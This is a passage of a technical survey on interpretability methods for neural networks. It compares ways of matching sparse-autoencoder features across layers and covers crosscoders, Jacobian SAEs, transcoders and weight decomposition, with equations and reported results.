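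A third study, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024), matched features by when they are active. It correlated the activations of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over ten million tokens. One feature for panic was recognizable from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. This feature was not typical, since at a threshold of 0.95 more than half of the features in each layer had no counterpart in the next, and in later layers the share rose to 80%.

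This seems to contradict the Gemma results, in which matching worked best in later layers. The models and criteria differ, and 0.95 is a strict threshold, so both results may be right. Balcells and colleagues also looked for the missing features in the part of the stream that the next SAE fails to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. The next SAE could still have represented them with a combination of other features. Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds can also show this kind of mismatch, as discussed below.

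### Matching by context

Decoder directions become harder to compare as layers get further apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, therefore represent a feature by the tokens that activate it most. Each token gets a weight in proportion to the feature's activation, and both features' tokens are represented by their activation vectors in the same layer. The distance between features $i$ and $k$ is the cost of turning one weighted set of tokens into the other:

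$$D(i,k) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \; \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\, c(x_p, x_q)$$

Here $\gamma_{pq}$ is the mass moved from token $p$ of the first feature to token $q$ of the second, and $c$ is the distance between the two tokens' vectors. The rows and columns of $\gamma$ must add up to the tokens' weights. Each feature is matched to its nearest neighbour under $D$. Transport moves mass between tokens within each comparison, so the features themselves don't divide their mass the way the weekend feature did.

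A language model described 100 matched pairs of features and judged whether the two descriptions were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs that were:

| | GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13 | Gemma 2 2B, layers 0 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport distance | 68.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| Nearest cosine | 66.2 | 12.4 | 20.4 | 8.4 |
| SAE Match | 55.6 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 8.0 |

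The large advantage in Gemma is likely due to which activations the SAEs describe, although Cao and colleagues don't give this explanation. Their GPT-2 SAEs describe the residual stream, while the Gemma SAEs describe MLP outputs, which contain only what each layer adds to the stream. A direction that persists in the stream may not appear again in the next MLP's output, so cosine similarity finds fewer matches.

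The rating also favors the transport distance, because the model wrote its descriptions from the tokens that activate each feature, and the distance uses the same information. Better agreement in meaning didn't make the matches clearly better substitutes. When the researchers replaced features with their matches and measured the language model's loss, the methods hardly differed. For GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, the loss was 3.775 with transport, 3.774 with nearest cosine and 3.776 with SAE Match.

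They also used the distance to compress circuits, which are graphs of the features that contribute to one output. In circuits of 200 features, they clustered similar features from all layers into 20 "supernodes". To test these, they asked a language model to identify a held-out member of a supernode from a description of the others. It succeeded 64% of the time for Gemma and 74% for GPT-2, compared with 62% and 72% for supernodes based on SAE Match. The supernodes make a circuit easier to read, but they group features by similar meaning, so parts such as fur and pointed ears end up in different supernodes even if they combine into one later feature.

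### One code for several layers

Matching can't undo the duplication of training a separate SAE for each layer. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes such collections as expensive to train and often redundant. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues developed at the AI company Anthropic, learns one code for all the layers instead. With $a^l$ as the activations of layer $l$ on one token, it computes

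$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimizes

$$\sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat a^l \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert$$

averaged over tokens. Feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ but a separate direction $d_i^l$ in each layer. The length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present in the layer.

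Without the penalty, a crosscoder is close to the coupled NMF of Saini and Papalexakis. Both methods reconstruct every layer from one shared, non-negative code. Coupled NMF has to solve for the code of each new input, while a crosscoder computes it with a learned encoder. A crosscoder's directions can also contain negative entries, and its dictionary has thousands of features instead of about twenty, with only a few active at a time.

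The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's directions across layers. A panic feature that spans six layers therefore incurs the same penalty as six single-layer features with the same activations. The advantage of merging them comes from the dictionary's limited size, since the merged feature leaves room for five others. If the penalty instead used the length of all six directions joined into one vector, it would be lower for the merged feature than for the six separate ones, and features would tend to look more persistent than they are.

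In an 18-layer language model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. This confirms that the layers share a lot of structure. The comparison favors the crosscoder, which has 18 times as many weights because each of its features has a direction in every layer. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers before and after it.

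The fading can be misleading, because the crosscoder's penalty on vector length can make a feature seem absent from a layer where it is only weak. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes a vector of length $c$ to one layer, and the crosscoder learns a vector of length $x$ in the right direction. It minimizes $(c - x)^2 + \lambda x$, so the best length is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.8, and a contribution of 0.1 disappears.

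Minder, Dumas and colleagues documented this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), using crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version rather than comparing two layers. Some features that appeared to be new in the chat model were also present in the base model. They greatly reduced the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest activations in each batch of tokens. A crosscoder that seems to show the layer where a feature begins could be misleading in the same way.

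### What about composition?

Matching and crosscoders mainly find features that persist across layers, which are common because of residual connections. Matching by nearest neighbours or assignment pairs each feature with one similar feature in another layer, and a crosscoder feature is by definition active to the same degree in all its layers. Neither method suits a composed feature, which is usually built from several features that don't resemble it.

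The earlier example, in which the cat and dog neurons share one fur detector, shows how a crosscoder can hide composition. On a cat photo, a single cat feature that covers fur, pointed ears and the cat neuron has length √2 in the lower layer and 1 in the upper, for a penalty of 2.41. With a separate feature for fur, the penalty is 1 for fur and 2 for the remaining cat feature, or 3 in total. The two solutions were equally good under coupled NMF, but the crosscoder's penalty is lower when fur has no feature of its own. A separate fur feature helps only if fur often appears without these animals, or if the dictionary is too small to include fur in every animal's feature.

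A crosscoder's encoder also reads from all layers at once, so a feature's activation in layer 2 can depend on information that the model computes only in layer 10. Lindsey and colleagues describe causal variants that avoid this by reading from earlier layers and reconstructing only later ones.

Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs go a little further by indicating where a feature was created. If a feature matches only an MLP's output, that MLP probably created it. The graphs do not identify the earlier features that the MLP used to do so.

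Balcells and colleagues looked directly for later features that combine earlier ones. They call an earlier feature necessary for a later one if the earlier feature is nearly always active when the later one is, and sufficient if the later feature is nearly always active when the earlier one is. A later feature with two necessary predecessors might be an AND gate, and one with two sufficient predecessors might be an OR gate. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 had two necessary predecessors in layer 1, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names such as "Estonia".

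These are plausible candidates, but an AND gate also requires the later feature to be active whenever both predecessors are. And two earlier features that always fire on the word "Estonia" would both count as necessary even if the later feature used only one of them, just as $a$ and $b$ were indistinguishable in the five-neuron example. When Balcells and colleagues removed some earlier features, the average effect on later ones increased with the similarity scores, but the relationship was loose. They note that removing one of two redundant causes would show no effect.

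Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied combinations of a feature $s$ in the stream before a layer and a feature $u$ in its MLP output that together predict a feature $t$ in the stream after it. For each combination, they calculated

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\text{standard deviation of } t}$$

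which is high when $s$ and $u$ together go with more of $t$ than the two would separately. They then removed $u$ from the MLP's output on tokens where $s$ was also active, and counted the effect as strong if $t$ changed by at least two standard deviations.

In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, 38,125 of 262,735 combinations had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither $s$ nor $u$ had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with $t$, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4. Cosine matching would therefore miss most of them. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations. Of these, 12,139 had a strong effect, and in 53.6% of those 12,139, both similarities were below 0.7.

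This is the clearest evidence that matching by cosine overlooks much of what one feature does to another, but it doesn't rule out simple measures based on weights. If $u$ has activation $f_u$, removing it subtracts $f_u\, d_u$ from the stream, so the input to feature $t$ changes by exactly

$$f_u \; w_t \cdot d_u$$

where $w_t$ is the row of the encoder that reads $t$. The relevant product is between $u$'s decoder direction and $t$'s encoder row, which can be large even if the decoder directions of $u$ and $t$ have a low cosine. This product would have been a fairer baseline than cosine similarity.

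The experiment also doesn't show that $t$ needs both features, because the researchers removed only $u$ and didn't compare the effect on tokens where $s$ was inactive. A smaller experiment partly addresses this. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of $s$ and $u$, removing $s$ changed $u$ by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of cases. Together, the experiments support a chain in which a stream feature drives an MLP feature, which then drives a new stream feature. Composition would require several different features to drive the same $u$.

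### When are two features the same?

Anyone who matches features between layers assumes that the features belong to the model and not to one training run of the SAE. That assumption is doubtful because Fel and colleagues found that the features of a standard SAE change a lot from one random seed to another.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference, and with 50 million tokens, 29% did. Yet the SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features.

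Ghosh and colleagues also prove that agreement between two assignments of features, one by encoder rows and one by decoder directions, is weak evidence of a good match. Both assignments can choose the same partner because it is the best available, even if it is only moderately similar in both comparisons.

Two features with identical directions can do different things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activation can differ completely. Suppose two features add the same vector to the stream, one on French text and the other on German text. Their cosine similarity is 1, but removing either one affects only text in its own language.

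They also relate both kinds of similarity to the effect on the model's output. If the rest of the model is approximately linear, with a fixed matrix $J$ that turns changes in the activations into changes in the output, then

$$\text{similarity of effects} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens. The effects can't be more similar than the activations, however well the directions agree. The second term compares the directions as the later layers see them, so even perpendicular directions can have the same effect if $J$ maps them to the same output.

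Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has similar effects in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer from different seeds and matched 128 features from each SAE one-to-one with features in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

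Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when the matches were shuffled among trained features. In another check, Li moved the encoder rows of a copied SAE to other features but left every decoder direction in place. No pair passed, even though the matched directions were identical.

A comparison at the layer itself predicted the outcome well. If $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations and $r$ the ratio of the activations' overall sizes, the relative squared difference between what the features add is

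$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Even with the most favorable $r$, this is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so it can fall to a quarter only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with the same direction and an activation cosine of 0.5 would clearly fail. Li's predictions from this formula were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting, compared with 3.4% for a rule based only on decoder and encoder directions. Li added the formula after seeing the first results, but it also did better on a second sample of features.

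The pass rates may not apply to language models. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and in one setting an average of 552 of the 6,144 features were active on each token, far more than in the Gemma SAEs.

### Controls for matches between layers

A control for cross-layer matching is to first match two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds. Suppose 60% of the features in layer 8 have a match in a second SAE of layer 8, and 45% have one in layer 9. Then 55% of the features have no match in layer 9, but only 15 of those percentage points can be attributed to the change of layer, since 40% have no match even within layer 8. The main experiments of the cross-layer studies above don't include this baseline, so it is unclear how many of Balcells and colleagues' disappearing features actually disappeared. The SAEs should also be trained on the same amount of data and have similar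 numbers of active features, since both affect the match rate.

Matched features should have similar directions and activations, and they should score much higher than shuffled pairs. Li's formula could serve as a first filter if one rescales the activations to account for growth in the residual stream.

Ablation results are harder to interpret between layers than between seeds. Removing a feature in layer 8 also removes whatever layer 9 would have computed from it, while removing its match after layer 9 leaves those results in the residual stream. The two removals can therefore affect the output differently even if the feature persisted perfectly. A pair that passes Li's test is a convincing match, but one that fails may still be the same feature.

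If an earlier feature is part of a later one, removing it should weaken the later feature much more than removing an equally active feature that is not a proposed part. This is the right way to test composition, rather than measuring similarity. The links should also reappear when new SAEs are trained on both layers, though one feature may split into several. If each feature independently has a 60% chance of being found again, a link between two features would reappear only about 36% of the time, even if the model had not changed.

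## Choosing features so that few interact between adjacent layers

Matching compares features after training has fixed them. Training two SAEs separately does not favor features that feed only a few features of the next layer, although Olah and colleagues asked in 2018 for groups that compose cleanly into later ones. Since 2024, several methods have taken the links between layers into account when choosing features. One rotates each layer's coordinates, others train sparse features, and the most recent splits the weights instead of the activations.

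### Two features and four derivatives

The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that shows how each later feature changes with each earlier one. Suppose two earlier features produce the later features $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$. With the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry is non-zero, so a diagram needs four links. Now describe each layer by the sum and the difference of its two features, divided by √2 to keep lengths the same. The later sum is three times the earlier sum, and the later difference equals the earlier one:

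$$J' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two links are now enough, and the network still computes exactly what it did before. Interaction is sparse when most entries of the Jacobian are zero or nearly zero, so that each later feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes from input to input. If the Jacobian at a second input had 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the original coordinates would need two links, and the sum and difference would need four. No rotation of the two layers gives two links on both inputs. A method therefore has to compromise between inputs, or use more features than the layer has dimensions and activate different ones on different inputs.

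### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, took the first route. Their method (LIB) gives each layer new coordinates, at most as many as it has dimensions. It starts at the last layer, where it only centers the activations and rotates them onto their principal components, and works back toward the input. For every other layer, the steps are:

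1. Center the activations, rotate them onto their principal components, drop components with almost no variance and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features, which already have their final coordinates, with respect to this layer's directions.
3. Stack the Jacobians of all inputs into one tall matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much a small step along them changes the next layer.
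4. Rotate the activations onto these directions, drop those with almost no effect and multiply each remaining one by its singular value.

Step 4 is the main difference from PCA, which keeps a direction with high variance even if nothing downstream uses it. After the last step, a feature's size reflects its effect on the next layer.

In a linear network, these steps would normally link each feature to only one feature of the next layer, as in $J'$. This would look like persistence, so the diagram can show composition only where the network is nonlinear. When there are many different Jacobians, the singular vectors are a guess at the sparsest coordinates, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not proved that this guess is always right.

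Step 1 also leaves neurons $a$ and $b$ in the five-neuron example merged, as NMF does, even though they feed different upper neurons. Their difference is zero on every input, so the method drops it before computing any derivatives.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure the links with integrated gradients, taking the root mean square over the dataset so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. They treat each bias as the weight of an additional neuron that is always 1. With ReLUs, scaling all activations together then leaves every gradient unchanged, so integrated gradients reduce to activation times gradient. In the five-neuron example, the constant neuron's credit of −1 offsets the double credit that $b$ and $c$ get for $Q$, but integrated gradients still don't show that $c$ suppresses $P$.

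They test the links by removing them one at a time. To remove a link, they compute the later feature with the earlier feature set to zero, compute all the other later features normally, and run the rest of the network on the result. They remove the smallest links first and count how many must remain to preserve performance. This is a better test than removing a whole feature because it checks the link itself.

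| Network | Fewer links needed than with PCA? | Features easier to interpret than with PCA? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, attention layer | Yes, in 5 of 5 training runs | No consistent difference |
| Modular addition, MLP | In 3 of 5 runs | No consistent difference |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes, in every layer and run | One clear case |
| TinyStories-1M | Yes, in attention and MLP layers | No |
| GPT-2 Small | Slightly, in some early attention layers and most MLPs | No |

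The first network is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent numbers by waves of a few frequencies, so a feature is easy to interpret if a single frequency explains it. The researchers examined the ten most important features in each of three layers, over five runs. A single frequency explained over 90% of the variance in 74 of 150 LIB features and 68 of 150 principal components, though LIB's whole advantage came from one run. LIB was better at leaving out directions with no apparent use. In the middle layer, the researchers counted about 14 of these among the principal components and 3 among the LIB features.

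The CIFAR-10 network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and was only about 47% accurate. It kept this accuracy with just 25 links between each pair of adjacent layers. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. In the last layer, this direction ranked a random vehicle and a random animal correctly 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the whole network.

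The animal–vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance in this direction. To test whether the rest mattered, the researchers set each image's value along the direction to the average for its true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. They take this as support for their interpretation, and it does show that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. But the change also gives the network the correct animal–vehicle label, which could raise accuracy by more than the loss of a second, less important function lowers it.

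In GPT-2 Small, the first four LIB directions encoded a token's position in the text, but most others had no clear meaning. PCA gave similar results. In either basis, between 80% and 95% of the links could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, an increase the researchers call relatively large. They conclude that LIB does not achieve its goal on language models, and suspect that the limit on the number of features is the cause.

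### Training two SAEs together

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this limit. They train one SAE on the input $x$ of an MLP and another on its output $y$, and add a penalty on the derivatives between the two sets of features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

Each SAE keeps only its $k$ most active features on each token. $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, taken through the input SAE's decoder, the MLP and the output SAE's encoder. When $\lambda = 0$, the loss is the same as for two ordinary SAEs. Both SAEs have decoder directions of length 1, so training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling the features.

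With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens per batch, the Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But with $k = 32$, only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries per token are non-zero. These have a simple formula in a standard MLP with input weights $W_1$ and output weights $W_2$:

$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(W^{\text{enc}}_{y}\, W_2\big)\; \mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\; \big(W_1\, W^{\text{dec}}_{x}\big)$$

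From right to left, $W_1$ maps the directions of the active input features to the MLP's neurons. Each neuron multiplies the change in its input by its current slope $\phi'(z)$, and $W_2$ and the encoder rows of the active output features turn the result into changes in those features. This takes three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs this way for a small model took 72 minutes, slightly longer than the 66 minutes for two ordinary SAEs.

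The main results come from Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters. With $\lambda$ around 0.5, far fewer derivatives exceeded 0.01 than with ordinary SAEs, and the language model's loss on reconstructed activations was only slightly higher. Larger penalties made the reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Descriptions of the features predicted their activity about as well as descriptions of ordinary SAE features did.

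A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a large one. They lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), and the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, the output feature was close to its threshold and switched off. This is good evidence that when the derivative between two active features is near zero, changing the input feature has almost no effect on the output feature.

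The Jacobian does not cover inactive output features, because their derivatives are zero by construction. If an input feature keeps an output feature out of the top 32, the Jacobian entry for that pair is still zero. $c$ and $P$ have the same problem.

The penalty doesn't separate $a$ from $b$ either. If $P$ and $Q$ are the output features, then on the first input the derivative of $P$ is 1 with respect to a feature for $a$ alone, but only 0.71 with respect to a merged feature for $a$ and $b$, because a step of length 1 along the merged direction raises $a$ by 0.71. The same holds for $b$ and $Q$ on the second input. The merged feature therefore has the lower penalty, and it leaves room for another active feature. It affects $P$ on one input and $Q$ on another, but the loss doesn't penalize this because it counts links separately for each token.

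Even when few features interact, the links that remain may not combine features into new ones. One of the strongest pairs in Pythia-410m connects an input feature and an output feature that both respond to words like "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t". This looks more like a feature passing through the MLP than a new one built from parts. Farnik and colleagues leave a proper interpretation of the pairs to future work.

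### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing both sides of it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a wider network with sparse features $z$ to produce the MLP's output from its input $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - W_{\text{dec}}\, z - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

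Nothing here penalizes links between layers, but the design makes them easy to calculate. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $t$ is the same product of activation, encoder row and decoder direction as for SAE features in the residual stream:

$$z_i \; (w_t \cdot d_i)$$

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. An SAE on an MLP's input has no fixed link to an SAE on its output, because the MLP's slopes differ between tokens. The product can also be negative, so it can show suppression even when the later feature is inactive. If the features were the neurons of the five-neuron example, $c$ would have a link of −1 to $P$. But a transcoder would probably merge $a$ and $b$ earlier, since training penalizes two active features more than one.

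Dunefsky and colleagues used these links to work out what a feature in GPT-2 Small responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. The feature received input from semicolon features on the same token and, through attention, from features for years, an opening parenthesis and surnames on earlier tokens. The surname feature was linked to separate features for Eastern European and English surnames. They guessed that the original feature marks semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this by checking the texts that activated it most.

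This is one of the clearest examples of composition from any of the methods so far. Several dissimilar features combine into a new one over two steps. The confirmation shows what the new feature responds to, but it doesn't test whether the original network builds the feature from those parts.

Transcoders also reproduced a model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did with the same number of active features, although the learning rate was tuned only for transcoders. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They then studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features in layer 10 recovered most of the model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to do as well. The full transcoder still performed worse than the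 original MLP, and adding the 24th feature made the result sharply worse.

### Features that write to several layers

Separate transcoders may learn the same feature again in every layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. If $a^{m}$ stands for the features that read from layer $m$, the reconstruction of the MLP output in layer $l$ is

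$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{m \le l} W^{m \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{m}$$

They trained all layers together. In an 18-layer model, they replaced every MLP with the largest version, which had ten million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, more than with separate transcoders. The prompts were fairly hard, since the original model got them all right but with less than 80% confidence.

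To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add back whatever the transcoder misses. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of this correction. Each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, which are the links of a graph. Removing the least influential nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behavior it explains. The graph doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another.

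They rely mainly on graphs for single prompts because the fixed products between weights were often harder to interpret in this larger set of features, although Dunefsky and colleagues valued those products for covering all texts. Many pairs of features have a non-zero product but are rarely active together, so a table of these products contains links that the model hardly ever uses.

### Splitting the weights

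All these methods describe activations, or approximate an MLP with a different network. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. Working mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, they write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder that training keeps small:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

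Each term $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It responds to the direction $V_c$ in its input activations and writes in the direction $U_c$. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by some $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with these altered weights. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be fully present, absent or anything in between. Training minimizes five terms:

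- the change in the model's output when the $m_c$ are random
- the change in the output when an optimizer chooses the $m_c$ to do as much damage as possible
- the total importance, so that few subcomponents count on each token
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which encourages splitting them into simpler ones
- the size of the remainder $\Delta$

The five-neuron example shows what changes. The weights from $a$, $b$ and $c$ to $P$ and $Q$ split into one subcomponent per upper neuron:

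$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Input 1 needs only the first subcomponent, input 2 needs only the second, and input 3 needs neither. Weakening a subcomponent that an input doesn't need, by any amount, leaves $P$ and $Q$ unchanged on that input. So $a$ and $b$ end up in different subcomponents although they always fire together, and the −1 shows that $c$ suppresses $P$. The data also allow another solution, which replaces $a$ in the first subcomponent with the average of $a$ and $b$ and puts the remainder into a subcomponent that reads only their difference. That subcomponent would never be important, because the difference is always zero.

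Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were ever used. An average token needed 205. The table shows the model's loss with different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

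| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

The loss rises by only 0.24 when the model uses just the important subcomponents, but the gap looks much larger in the last column because lowering the loss even a little late in training takes a great deal of computation.

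For a given number of active parts, the decomposition reproduced the model better than transcoders and cross-layer transcoders when they replaced all four MLPs. But Braun and colleagues had trained the decomposition to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match the MLPs' outputs. The decomposition's advantage disappeared when all methods had the same objective, though it still did better on tests that differed from its training. Once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, a language model was about as good at spotting the odd one out among texts that activate a subcomponent as among texts that activate a transcoder feature.

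A complete component can combine subcomponents from several matrices, and so from several layers. These subcomponents would be grouped because the network needs them on the same inputs, so they would not have to be matched across layers afterwards. Braun and colleagues describe a clustering method for finding such components but rarely used it, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already. Their results for language models therefore mostly concern subcomponents of single matrices, which they link by attribution, as in other methods. In attention layers, these subcomponents are usually spread over several heads, the parallel units that most earlier studies analyzed one by one.

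### Does the sparsity come from the network or from the penalty?

A penalty on links will reduce links in any network, even one without a simple structure. LIB, which has no such penalty, found dense links in GPT-2 Small, while Jacobian SAEs, which have one, found sparse links in similar models. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation for the dense links is that language models have more features than dimensions, but the contrast could also mean that the penalty produced much of the sparsity.

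Farnik and colleagues first consider whether the penalty simply makes all derivatives smaller, which would also leave fewer of them above a threshold. The matrix $J$ from the beginning of this section shows how to tell:

| | Sum of absolute values | Root of summed squares | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 6 | 3.16 | 2 |
| $J$ with every entry halved | 3 | 1.58 | 1 |
| $J'$ | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |

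Shrinking the matrix's entries lowers all three measures by the same proportion. Making the matrix sparser lowers the first, but the largest value can stay the same or rise. In Pythia-70m, a smaller model, the penalty lowered the measures that depend on many entries and hardly changed those that depend on the few largest. The derivatives became slightly smaller overall, but most of the effect came from increased sparsity.

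Their second reply is a comparison with randomly initialized transformers. This control matters because Heap and colleagues, whom they cite, had found that features of ordinary SAEs look about as interpretable in random transformers as in trained ones. The Jacobians were much sparser in trained models, with or without the penalty, and the penalty also made a bigger difference there, so the penalty alone can't explain these results.

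The control is convincing evidence that training creates some of the sparsity. The evidence would be stronger if the derivatives were rescaled to the same overall size, because the comparison counts values above fixed thresholds and random weights may produce larger derivatives. The control also compares averages, so it can't show that a particular link is real.

Cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps in a computation. Their penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so writing to additional layers adds relatively little to the penalty, as it would in a crosscoder. Suppose a model first computes "weekend" from "Saturday", and a later MLP computes "day off" from "weekend". A faithful description needs one feature for each step. If each feature writes a vector of length 1, their lengths total 2. A single "Saturday" feature that writes "weekend" to the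 first MLP's output and "day off" to the second's has a concatenated length of only 1.41. Its reconstruction is just as good, but the graph shows both results coming directly from "Saturday" and hides the dependence of "day off" on "weekend", which is what anyone studying composition most needs to see.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model, even where the outputs match exactly. They therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses mostly matched the graphs. In the weekend example, increasing "Saturday" would raise "day off" in both the original model and the replacement. To tell the two apart, one would have to remove "weekend" between the two layers, which would make "day off" disappear only in the original model.

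Braun and colleagues respond to the objection by making their test harder to pass. A decomposition could lower its penalty by using many narrow subcomponents and marking only one as important on each token. But the test could then switch the others back on in any combination, and their combined effect would ruin the output. The results fit this argument. When the researchers raised the number of available subcomponents from half the standard number to four times it, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries used more features.

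The same test shows the limits of the decomposition. With 20 optimization steps to find the most damaging combination, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, so supposedly unimportant subcomponents could destroy the model's behavior. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and an optimizer with enough freedom might indeed build a new computation from parts the model doesn't need on that input. But this makes it unclear when a failure should count against the decomposition. They also say there are probably several ways to define a simple component and they aren't confident theirs is the best, so a different penalty might divide the same weights differently.
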